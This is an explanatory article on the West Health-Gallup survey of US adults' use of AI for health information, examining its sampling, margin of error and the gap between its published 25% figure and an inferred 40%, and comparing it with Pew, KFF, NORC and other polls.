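# The West Health-Gallup survey on Americans' use of AI for health advice

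## How the survey was done

In April 2026 the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America reported that one in four US adults had used artificial intelligence (AI) for health information or advice. More than half of recent users said they used it to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor, and 14% had skipped a visit because of the advice they got.

Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025. West Health announced the result on 15 April 2026 in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, and Raynes and Maese gave Gallup's account of the same data in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

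### The two sponsors

West Health is a group of nonprofit organisations funded solely by the philanthropists Gary and Mary West. It includes a foundation and an institute in San Diego and a policy center in Washington, and it works to lower healthcare costs so that older people can keep living independently. Gallup is an American polling company. The two have run surveys together since 2018, mostly on the cost and quality of care and access to it.

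West Health-Gallup describe their joint center as combining Gallup's opinion research with West Health's knowledge of healthcare and ageing. The center keeps a public database of its survey questions, which includes details that are not in the press release, such as the number of people who answered each question.

West Health advocates for lower health care costs, and a finding that some people turn to chatbots because they cannot pay a doctor supports that cause. This is a reason to read the question wording closely, but a weaker reason to doubt the sample, because Gallup drew it from a standing panel that it also uses for other clients.

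### From a random address to a percentage

The Gallup Panel is a group of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. Gallup started it in 2004 and says it has about 100,000 members. People can join only if Gallup invites them, and it finds them by dialing landline and mobile numbers at random or drawing home addresses at random. Those who sign up by mail need an identification number that works only once. Gallup (2022) says this rule and random selection keep out bots and professional survey takers.

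Gallup usually invites only part of the panel to a given survey. It sorts members into demographic groups and accounts for differences in how often each group replies. Gallup pays participants a few dollars for most surveys.

In the AI survey, members with internet access filled in a web questionnaire, and members without regular access mailed back a printed one. Some other panels instead give offline members an internet connection, but Gallup objects that people given a connection no longer represent the offline population. The objection has some merit here, because a web-only survey would miss many of the people least likely to have used a chatbot and would probably overstate AI use.

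The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of selection. Gallup then typically adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The targets come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. If adults under 30 made up 10% of respondents but 20% of the population, for example, each of their answers would count about double. Because the sample has to match on several traits at once, Gallup uses a procedure called raking, which corrects for one trait after another and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

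### What random recruitment protects against

Survey researchers call this kind of panel probability-based because its members are invited at random. The common alternative is the opt-in sample, made up of volunteers who join through advertisements, reward sites or sign-up pages. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center compared three samples of each type from the summer of 2021, with 29,937 respondents in all. Pew checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from large federal surveys. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

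Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "yes" whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the panels. This matters for the West Health-Gallup survey because its most quoted results include small shares of yes answers, such as the 14% who skipped a visit, and careless respondents could produce half of such a figure. However, Pew withheld the names of the three panels it tested, and all of them recruited by address only, so its accuracy figures are only indirect evidence about Gallup's panel.

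Gallup invites people to join its panel at random, but most decline. Its typical recruitment rate is about 10%, and about 40% of invited members answer an ordinary survey that stays open for a week. West Health gives no response rate for the AI survey. West Health-Gallup's *Methodology* lists a rate of 51% among panel members for a larger survey that the center ran in the summer of 2025. Multiplying the recruitment rate by these response rates suggests that four or five of every 100 people Gallup first approaches answer a particular survey, before accounting for members who drop out of the panel.

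Gallup describes the panel as representative because every household had an equal and known chance of selection. Pew is more careful, saying that researchers know the chance of selecting an address but not the chance that the person living there will join and keep answering. Weighting can correct for differences in age, education and the other traits it uses, but not for differences between people of the same age and education who join and those who refuse. Even after weighting, all three of Pew's panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, because politically engaged people are more willing to join. Gallup's members may likewise be more willing than their neighbours to try a chatbot or look up a symptom, and the weights would not reveal this.

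Memory can also affect the answers, because most of the health questions cover the past 30 days and respondents have to recall whether they did small things, such as reading an answer on a search page, within that time. One group of questions has no time limit. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* gives their opening words as "Has an AI tool or chatbot ever…", so the percentages for these questions, including those on unsafe advice, are not monthly rates.

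Answering a survey question can also take more than memory. For *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked respondents whether information or advice from AI had led them not to see "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen." A provider is a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients. Respondents must judge what they would have done without the AI, which would be just as hard if the sample were perfect.

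### The margin of error

Gallup states a maximum margin of sampling error of ±2.1 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This margin accounts for chance in who ended up in the sample. If that were the only source of error and Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true figure.

For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

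Here p is the fraction of respondents who gave a particular answer, and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With n = 5,660, that maximum is 0.013, or ±1.3 percentage points, well below Gallup's figure.

The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, rather than the 1.3 points expected from a simple random sample of the same size, because of weighting and sample design. When some answers count several times as much as others, a few people can move the result, which makes the estimate less stable. The design effect is the estimate's variance divided by the variance a simple random sample of the same size would have. Since the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, the design effect here is (2.1 ÷ 1.3)², or about 2.6. The 5,660 respondents therefore give roughly the precision of a simple random sample of 2,180 people.

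A design effect of 2.6 is high but plausible. The center's 2025 survey of 19,535 respondents had a design effect of 3.3, partly because it sampled small states heavily, with 337 respondents from Wyoming and 441 from California. In the six states where that survey used only panel members, the design effects ranged from 1.6 to 1.9.

Many of the best-known findings come from smaller groups, for which West Health says only that the margins of error are higher. The question on skipped visits had 2,407 respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.0 points at 50%, and the same design effect of 2.6 raises it to about ±3.2. For the 14% who said they had skipped a visit, the margin is about ±2.2 points, or a range of roughly 12% to 16%.

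These margins for the smaller group are the author's estimates, not Gallup's. They assume that the weights vary as much among the 2,407 as in the whole sample, but they do not depend heavily on that assumption. For a result of 14%, a design effect of 1.7 would give a margin of ±1.8 points, and one of 3.3 would give ±2.5. Breakdowns by age or income are less precise. The center's database shows no results for groups of fewer than 200 respondents, and a group of 200 would have a margin of about ±11 points for a result of 50%.

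### Who answered which question

Readers need to know who was asked each question to interpret its percentages. Some questions went to everyone in the survey. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* lists 5,630 respondents, and a question about how comfortable people feel sharing physical health issues with an AI tool lists 5,633. The trust question therefore includes answers from people who have never asked a chatbot about their health, although West Health's release reports trust only among recent users.

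Other questions, including the one on skipped visits, went only to recent AI health users, meaning respondents who had used an AI tool for a health topic in the 30 days before they answered. Another of these questions asks how helpful the information was, and West Health-Gallup's *Helpfulness of AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,397 answers. The questionnaire seems to have identified this group with a question about seven topics, from physical symptoms to preparing for a doctor's visit. That question appears in West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* and covers only the past 30 days, despite the word "ever" in the title.

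The counts are unweighted, so dividing 2,407 by 5,660 does not give the share of Americans who use AI for health. They also vary slightly by question because the database leaves out anyone who skipped that question. This may explain why some of the database's percentages are higher than the published ones. In the release, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly, while the figure in West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)* is 73%. Percentages would be lower if the total included people who skipped the question, but neither sponsor explains the difference.

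### What counted as an AI tool

The survey asked about use of an "AI tool or chatbot", which covered much more than ChatGPT. Respondents chose from a list of tools, once for those they had ever used and once for those they had used for health in the past 30 days. The table combines West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used* and *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*. People could choose several answers, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

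| Type of tool | Ever used, for any purpose (all adults) | Used for health in the past 30 days (recent AI health users) |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 51% | 61% |
| AI within a web search, such as Google's summaries | 49% | 55% |
| Wearable device with AI features, such as Fitbit | 18% | 17% |
| Nutrition or fitness app with AI features | 7% | 8% |
| Symptom checker with AI features | 3% | 4% |
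| Mental health chatbot or app | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 3% | 3% |
| Don't know | 5% | 7% |
| Never used any | 25% | not offered |

Someone who glanced at a sleep score on a watch and someone who described chest pain to a chatbot could both count as users. The second row is the hardest to interpret because AI search summaries, which are AI-written answers shown above the ordinary web results, appear whether or not people want them, while people open a chatbot on purpose.

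How often Google shows an AI summary depends on how people search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as a question. They may appear even more often for health searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that they appeared for 84% of searches on baby care and pregnancy.

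Many people do not notice whether search results include an AI summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page on a health topic such as raw milk or water fluoridation. About four in five of the pages contained an AI summary. When asked afterwards whether they had seen one, 387 people (19%) answered wrongly. The researchers point to the label's small type and to readers who know little about AI and mistake the summary for ordinary text. These participants had only just looked at the page, while Gallup's respondents had to recall the past month.

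Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 13% of adults surveyed in August 2025 were not sure how often they came across these summaries. Among adults under 30, 62% said they saw them often or extremely often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may see more of them, but some of the gap could be because older people don't recognise them.

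People may also overreport their AI use by mistaking an ordinary search result for AI. Underreporting seems more likely, because AI summaries appear without being requested and under a small label. If so, the survey misses some people who read AI-written health information without knowing it, and its figures are closer to a measure of the AI use people are aware of.

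## The one-in-four figure and what it counts

The survey contains two different counts of the people who use AI for health. West Health and Gallup published one, the 25% that made the headlines. The other, about 40%, comes from comparing the center's database with the release.

### The published figure

Raynes and Maese report that 25% of Americans "have used" AI for health information or advice. They give no time limit, and they place the figure next to the 70% of adults who have used AI for any purpose. That 70% comes from West Health-Gallup's question about which AI tools people had ever used, where 25% had never used any and 5% did not know. Most readers would therefore assume that the health figure also covers use at any time.

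West Health converts the share into "over 66 million Americans", which implies a population of about 264 million adults. The margin of sampling error for a result of 25% is about ±1.8 points, which gives a range of roughly 61 million to 71 million people.

The Associated Press interpreted the figure differently, reporting in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) that roughly a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days. The reporters may have seen the questionnaire, or they may have carried over the 30-day limit from the follow-up questions, most of which cover only that period. Gallup uses the present tense on its page of West Health research, saying that one in four Americans "use" AI for health information.

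Another news report, FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, applied the 30-day limit to the wrong number. It said over 70% of respondents had used AI for some purpose in the past 30 days, but Gallup had asked about use at any time. It also said AI plays a role in the health care decisions of "nearly half of Americans". That figure seems to come from the 46% of recent AI health users who said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider.

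The exact wording of the question would settle what the 25% means, but neither sponsor has published it. The release and the article only paraphrase it, and the center's database gives the full wording of the other AI questions but does not seem to include this one. West Health's paraphrase mentions "physical or mental healthcare", while Raynes and Maese say only "healthcare" or "health".

The one-in-four figure more likely comes from a general question about health than from combined answers to separate questions, since neither sponsor describes it as a combined figure. But Gallup could have counted everyone who said they had asked AI about physical symptoms (23% of adults), mental health (10%) or both. That would give a total between 23% and 33%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

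### Seven topics in the past 30 days

Gallup also asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past 30 days to gather information or advice on each of seven topics. For nutrition or exercise, 24% said yes.

That is hard to reconcile with a total of 25%. If only a quarter of adults had used AI for health, 96% of them would have asked about nutrition or exercise in the past month, but the share among recent users in the release is 59%.

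The two percentages describe the same people as parts of different groups, so together they show how large the group of recent users is. Out of every 1,000 adults, 240 asked AI about nutrition or exercise. If those 240 people are 59% of all recent users, there must be 240 ÷ 0.59, or about 407, recent users among the 1,000. The general formula is:

share of adults who are recent users = share of all adults who asked about a topic ÷ share of recent users who asked about it

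The table applies it to every topic. The first column of figures comes from the database and the second from the release.

| Topic | All adults | Recent AI health users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 40.7% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 39.7% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39.1% |
| Explaining medical information, such as test results | 18% | 44% | 40.9% |
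| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39.5% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 41.7% |
| Preparing for a doctor's visit | 9% | not in the release | – |

Rounding can explain the differences between the rows. A published 24% could be anything from 23.5% to 24.5%, and 59% could be anything from 58.5% to 59.5%, so the result in the first row could be anywhere from 39.5% to 41.9%. Any value from 39.5% to 40.7% fits all six rows.

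About 40% of US adults, or roughly 105 million people, therefore seem to have used AI for at least one of the seven topics within 30 days. Gallup has not published this figure, which is inferred from percentages it did publish. The margin of sampling error is about ±2 points, as for any result near 40% in this survey.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than agreement between six separate surveys would be, because the same people gave all the answers. It shows that the database and the release describe the same group, but it doesn't show who answered the topic question. If Gallup had asked that question only of people who had ever used an AI tool, the 40% would apply to about three-quarters of adults, and recent users would be only about 30% of the population.

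The number of respondents makes this unlikely. The 2,407 recent users who answered West Health-Gallup's question about skipped visits are 42.5% of everyone surveyed. This percentage is unweighted, so it may not match the weighted 40%, but it is much closer to 40% than to 30%. The sponsors' estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit also requires a group of about this size.

### Small differences between the database and the release

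The calculation combines numbers from West Health-Gallup's database and the release, which do not fully agree. In the database, 62% of recent users said they used AI because they prefer to do their own research before seeing a doctor, compared with 59% in the release. The figures are 58% and 56% for research after a visit, and 70% and 67% for curiosity about what AI would say. Of the twelve reasons in the release, eleven have higher figures in the database, and the other, being unable to access a provider, is 16% in both.

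Random errors would go in both directions, so the pattern suggests a difference in method. West Health-Gallup probably leaves skipped items out of the database's percentages but not out of the release's. If just under 4% of recent users left each reason blank, all twelve pairs of figures would match within rounding.

People rarely skipped single questions. Only about 0.5% left the trust question blank, for example. A skip rate of 4% is still plausible for the question about reasons, because it was a long list of yes/no items and some respondents may have marked only those that applied to them.

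The question about types of AI tool supports this explanation. Respondents selected all the answers that applied, so Gallup could not tell a skipped item from a "no". The two percentages Gallup published from this question exactly match those in West Health-Gallup's database.

Unanswered items have only a small effect on the 40%, so they don't explain the gap between 25% and 40%. If 4% of all adults also skipped each topic, the database's shares are slightly too high and the true figure is about 39%.

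### Why a list of topics produces a higher figure

A difference in time period cannot explain the gap. People who used AI for health in the past 30 days are also among those who have ever used it, so the ever-used figure should be at least as high as the monthly one. If the 25% covers only the past 30 days, as the Associated Press reported, the two figures should be about equal.

At least 15% of adults, or about 40 million people, must have reported using AI for one of the seven topics without being counted in the 25%. They make up more than a third of all recent users. If the 25% comes from a general question, these people presumably answered no to it.

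One possible reason is that they did not think of their use of AI as getting health information. Swenson and Sanders interviewed a Texas woman who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, and she would probably say yes to either question. Someone who asked a chatbot for a week of high-protein dinners might say yes to "nutrition or exercise" but no to a question about healthcare. Nutrition and exercise was the most common topic, so even a modest number of people like this would widen the gap.

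People may also not count AI search summaries. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told Swenson and Sanders that he almost sees AI tools as "a better entry portal into web search". Someone who typed a symptom into Google and read the AI summary at the top of the page may think of that as a search rather than as using AI.

The figures are consistent with this. Among recent users, 61% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for health. That is about 24% of all adults, close to the published 25%. The other 39% named only other tools or did not know which they had used. They make up about 16% of adults, roughly the size of the gap. This could be a coincidence, because neither sponsor reports how the two groups answered the general question.

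Lists also help people remember. With a general question, respondents have to search their memory for anything that might qualify, and many will stop after a few seconds. A listed item such as "medication side effects" can remind someone of a quick question they asked two weeks earlier.

A list can also overcount users. People sometimes recall an event as more recent than it was, so some of those who said yes may have last used AI for health two months earlier. Seven items also give respondents seven chances to mark "yes" by mistake, and one mistake is enough to count someone as a recent user. If a different 1% of non-users made that mistake on each topic, the total would rise by about 4 points.

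Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true share were 25%, about 3% of non-users would have to mark each topic wrongly, and almost none of them could mark more than one. Recent users also chose about three of the seven topics on average, since the topics' shares among all adults add up to 117% and recent users are about 40% of adults. But many of them could still have chosen only one topic, possibly by mistake, so the true monthly figure could be a few points below 40%.

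Another survey of the same panel shows how much the wording matters. Gallup's *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice* reports on an online poll of panel members from 20 to 26 November 2025, during the West Health survey. Only 16% said they used AI for medical information or advice, the same share as used social media, while 73% turned to doctors or other professionals at a practice they regularly visit.

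Leaving out people without internet access should have made that figure higher, if anything. The low result probably comes from the question's wording and answer options. The word "medical" suggests illness and treatment more than diet or exercise, and people may name only the sources they use regularly. AI was also one of about a dozen options, including two kinds of medical website, so someone who read an AI search summary before opening a hospital's website could have chosen only the website.

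### Which figure to use

The 25% is the better estimate of how many Americans would say they have used AI for health information if someone asked them directly. It suits comparisons with other polls that ask one general question, and it is the figure the sponsors endorse. Until they publish the wording, the safest description is the share who "have used" AI for health, without adding "ever" or "in the past 30 days".

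The 40% is the better estimate of how many people got some health information from an AI tool in a given month. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients may have read AI-written answers should start from this figure, although it includes people who only asked about a workout. The best estimate of deliberate chatbot use is the 24% of adults who used a general chatbot for health in the past 30 days, though this is also an inference because it depends on the 40%.

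Percentages of recent users also apply to the 40% figure, not to West Health's 66 million. Multiplying the 59% who asked about nutrition or exercise by 66 million gives 39 million people, but the database shows that 24% of all adults, or about 63 million, did so.

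## What other surveys found between 2024 and 2026

The West Health-Gallup figure of 25% is near the middle of what other pollsters found in 2025 and 2026. Most surveys of randomly recruited Americans found that between 20% and 34% use AI for health. Two company-sponsored surveys found about 60%, and a November 2025 Gallup poll found 16%. Use has grown quickly, but differences in question wording explain more of this spread than growth does.

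### The surveys side by side

Pew Research Center asked about the subject three times, each time with a different question. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of adults in October 2025 got health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 20% used chatbots for medical advice in February 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% in June had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Pew's October 2026 report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), uses the same June interviews.

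A poll in February and March 2026 by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, found that 32% of adults had turned to AI in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health (KFF, 2026). A second KFF poll in May found that 29% used AI for health at least once a month (KFF, 2026).

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked people in October 2025 whether they had ever used AI to get health information. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that 27% had and another 24% thought they might.

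Businesses have also published surveys. Rock Health, which invests in and advises digital health companies, published *The tortoise and the hare of care*, and Verasight, a survey company, published *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*. Merck Manuals, a publisher of medical reference works, commissioned *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), for which The Harris Poll did the fieldwork.

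| Survey | Dates | Respondents | What people were asked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 25–30 June 2025 | 510 | How often they used a large language model for health information | Past year | 49% at least once |
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Whether they had used AI to get health information | Ever | 27% |
| Pasquini and colleagues (Pew) | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | How often they get health information from AI chatbots | No limit | 22% at least sometimes, 40% including "rarely" |
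| West Health-Gallup, published figure | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Use of AI for health information or advice (exact wording not published) | Unclear | 25% |
| West Health-Gallup, seven topics | Same survey | Same survey | Use of AI for each topic | Past 30 days | About 40% (inferred) |
| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | 8,000 | Use of a chatbot for any of four kinds of health information | Ever | 32% (16% a year earlier) |
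| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Whether they ever use chatbots to get medical advice | No limit | 20% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Whether they sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI | Past year | 32% |
| Merck Manuals | 26 February–2 March 2026 | 2,057 | Use of AI for medical information | Not stated | About 62% |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | How often they use AI for health information and advice | At least monthly | 29% (17% in June 2024) |
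| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Whether they ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | No limit | 34% |

### Why the results differ

The figures in the table do not rise with the length of the period covered, as they should. NORC's 27% covers any use at all, yet it is slightly below the 29% who told KFF that they use AI every month. Seven months of growth between the surveys and NORC's margin of error of ±4.1 points could explain the difference.

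They cannot account for the gap between NORC and Pew, which ran their surveys within two weeks of each other. Pew's figure is 40% if it includes everyone who gets health information from chatbots even rarely, 13 points more than NORC's. The answer options probably explain the difference. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182*, respondents chose from a five-step scale from "extremely often" to "never", and 18% chose "rarely". Someone who has asked a chatbot about a rash once or twice can easily choose "rarely", but if asked simply whether they have used AI for health information, they may forget or decide that it hardly counts.

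Verasight's results show a similar group, the 20% of adults who chose the option "just once or twice" in the past year. Without them, Verasight's total falls from 49% to 29%, close to what other pollsters found, though the survey had only 510 respondents and a margin of error of ±5.3 points. KFF's figures for social media show a similar pattern. In May, 60% of adults said they used social media for health at least occasionally, but in February and March, only about a third said they had sought health information there in the past year.

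Roughly a fifth of adults therefore seem to use AI for health so rarely that whether they count as users depends on the question asked. West Health-Gallup's two figures, 25% and about 40%, differ by almost as much, and infrequent users may partly explain that gap too.

Asking about a list of specific uses also raises the total, as it seems to have done in the West Health-Gallup survey. Pew's February and June surveys offer a fairly clean test, because both first asked whether people ever use a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives 49% for February and 51% for June, so the share hardly changed. In February, 42% of those users said they used chatbots for medical advice. In June, two-thirds of them chose at least one of the eight listed reasons, such as understanding lab results or getting health information quickly.

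Most of the rise from 20% to 34% of all adults must therefore come from how the question was worded. Someone who asks AI to explain a cholesterol result may not think of that as getting medical advice.

Merck Manuals' figure is harder to explain, but the wording of the question probably matters more than the online sample. In February, 60% of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results, so a figure near 60% would be unsurprising if respondents counted those summaries. The Harris Poll ran the survey during the same week as KFF's and found almost twice as many users, so growth doesn't explain the difference. Harris questioned people online, but in Pew's tests, estimates from opt-in samples missed the true figures by about 6 points on average, too little to explain a gap of about 30. Rock Health also used an online sample and found 32%.

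News reports have added to the confusion by attaching percentages to the wrong group. Guskin and Schreier (2026) wrote in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, for ABC News, that 20% of adults who used chatbots used them for medical advice. The correct figure for chatbot users is 42%, and 20% is the share of all adults.

### How fast use has grown

KFF measured growth by asking the same question in June 2024 and May 2026. The share of respondents using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%. The second poll's margin of error is ±3 points. If the first poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about ±4 points, so the true increase was probably between 8 and 16 points.

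The two KFF polls of 2026 also suggest that panel membership alone does not inflate the figures much, although members of a standing panel like Gallup's might be unusually willing to try AI. KFF drew its February sample mostly from such a panel. For the May poll, it instead mailed invitations to random addresses and contacted random prepaid mobile numbers, and still found 29%. Neither sample includes people who refuse every survey.

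Rock Health reports faster growth, from 16% to 32% in a single year. Its respondents matched the census on gender, age, region, race and income, but they all answered in English on their own computers, phones or tablets, which leaves out people who are offline or do not read English well. If the method stayed the same, this omission affects the estimated level of use more than the trend. Over the same year, use of more established digital sources such as online search and health websites grew by only 3 points.

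NORC has also repeated its survey. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

KFF's measure is the most informative of the three because it tracks monthly use. NORC and Rock Health count everyone who has ever used AI for health, including people who tried it once in 2023 and gave up, so their totals can rise even if nobody makes a habit of it. The share of monthly users can fall, so its rise from 17% to 29% is better evidence that regular use has spread.

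Pew's October and June figures are not evidence of a trend, because the questions differed and because in June Pew asked the health question only of people who had already said they use chatbots. Comparing October's 22% with June's 34% suggests a rise of 12 points in eight months. But June's question asked about any use, and October's figure for any use, including "rarely", was 40%, which would mean a fall of 6 points.

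Chatbot use for health seems to have grown about as fast as chatbot use in general. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, found that daily chatbot use for any purpose rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, a slightly larger proportional increase than KFF found for health use. People may therefore be asking more about their health because more of them use chatbots, not because health makes up a larger share of what they ask.

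This growth also means the West Health-Gallup figure is out of date. KFF's figure rose by an average of about half a percentage point a month, and at that pace West Health-Gallup's 25% in late 2025 would have become about 31% by late 2026. This is a rough estimate, because KFF measured monthly use and West Health-Gallup's published figure may not be monthly.

### Who uses AI for health

Age makes the largest and most consistent difference to whether people use AI for health. In Pew's June survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% aged 50 to 64 and 17% aged 65 and over. Rock Health found that 45% of Gen Z adults and 48% of Millennials did so, compared with 25% of Gen X and 12% of Baby Boomers. The main divide is around age 50. Adults in their thirties and forties use AI for health about as much as the youngest adults do, though the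 youngest are clearly more likely to use social media for health.

Mental health is an exception. In KFF's survey, 28% of adults under 30 said they had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over.

NORC's finding that use rose most among people aged 45 and over is compatible with these results, because older adults started from a lower base and can gain the most while still trailing. Pew's surveys may show the same catching up. In October 2025, adults aged 50 to 64 were half as likely as those under 30 to get health information from chatbots at least sometimes (16% against 32%). In June 2026, they were nearly three-quarters as likely to be chatbot health users. However, the new question in June listed lab results and doctors' diagnoses, which people in their fifties have more of, so the change in wording may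 explain part of the narrowing.

Use also varies by race and ethnicity. In June, 56% of Asian adults were chatbot health users, compared with 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of White adults. Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English, so the figure for Asian adults does not cover those who speak little English.

Part of this difference reflects age and other characteristics. Rock Health found that 41% of respondents from racial and ethnic minorities had used a chatbot for health, against 27% of White respondents. The odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) were 88% higher among minority respondents, but 33% higher after Rock Health adjusted for age, income, gender, education, insurance and self-reported health. Those characteristics therefore account for more than half of the original gap, but not all of it.

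Surveys differ on whether use rises with education and income. In Pew's June survey, it rose from 23% among people with a high school education or less to 44% among college graduates, and from 28% among lower-income adults to 48% among upper-income adults. NORC's first survey also found more use among people with more education and higher incomes. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by education or income, and in KFF's May poll, about three in ten people at every level of education and income used AI monthly.

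The samples explain some of this. Rock Health's online survey excludes people without internet access, who tend to be poorer and less educated, and excluding them would flatten the slope. That cannot explain KFF's result, because KFF also interviewed people by phone and sought out users of prepaid mobiles.

Pew's June questions may have widened the education gap. They started from general chatbot use, and several of the eight reasons apply only to people who have recently had a test, a diagnosis or a treatment to ask about. In October, Pew asked everyone how often they got health information from chatbots, and the gap was much smaller, at roughly 19% for people with a high school education or less and 29% for those with a postgraduate degree. Better-off Americans probably do use AI for health somewhat more, but how much more depends on how the question is asked.

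Pasquini and colleagues found that uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to get health information from chatbots, even after they accounted for age, income and other factors. KFF found no such difference in AI use for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults.

Attitudes to AI matter at least as much as any of these traits. In June, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about its spread used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Pew did not establish whether the excitement or the chatbot use came first, and good experiences with chatbots could make people more enthusiastic.

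### AI compared with doctors and search engines

Most people who use AI for health also use other sources. In KFF's poll of February and March, 80% of adults had sought health information from a health professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine, and 32% from AI. Pew asked about seven sources in October 2025, and chatbots were the least used. The table shows the share of adults who got health information from each source at least sometimes.

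| Source | At least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% |
| People with a similar health issue | 66% |
| Major health websites, such as WebMD | 60% |
| News organisations | 46% |
| Government health agencies | 45% |
| Social media | 36% |
| AI chatbots | 22% |

Almost three-quarters of Americans regularly used at least three of these seven sources, and 61% of those who got health information from chatbots also got it from social media.

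People are even less likely to start with AI. In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,494 adults where they had turned first for health information in the past three months. Search engines were the most common answer at 24%, then health professionals at 22%, and health websites and friends or family at 12% each. Only 8% had gone first to an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The share was also 8% among Gen Z, and it was highest among Millennials, at 11%.

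This result is consistent with KFF's monthly figure of 29%, because YouGov's respondents could name only one starting point. If KFF's figure still held in July, only about a quarter of monthly users went to AI first. Many of the others presumably ask a chatbot to explain something they already heard from a doctor or read online.

YouGov's 8% probably understates how often people read an AI answer first, because some of the 24% who began with a search engine will have seen an AI summary before any other result. KFF makes the same point about the 68% in its own poll.

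### Why company counts cannot be compared with polls

AI companies can measure use from their records, without relying on people's memory. The best-known figures are in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026). More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, which amounts to billions a week. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million did so every day.

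All of these figures are worldwide. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* misreported the last one as a count of Americans. That would be about 15% of US adults. In Pew's February survey, only 24% of adults used any chatbot daily for any purpose, so well over half of those daily users would have to ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) correctly describes the count as global.

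Even a count of messages from the United States alone could not be converted into a percentage of adults, because the number each person sends varies enormously. One in four of 800 million is 200 million people a week. If "billions" means at least two billion messages, they send an average of at least ten each, but one worried parent might send 60 in an evening and someone else a single question about ibuprofen.

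Counts of users avoid that problem, but each covers a single period, and pollsters usually ask about a month, a year or a lifetime. Forty million users a day adds up to 280 million over a week, spread over 200 million people, so the average weekly user asks about healthcare on only 1.4 days of the week. Converting the weekly share of users to a monthly one would require knowing how many people return from week to week. The monthly share would still be 25% if the same 200 million asked every week, but would reach 100% within four weeks if a different quarter asked each week. OpenAI's published totals are consistent with any share in that range.

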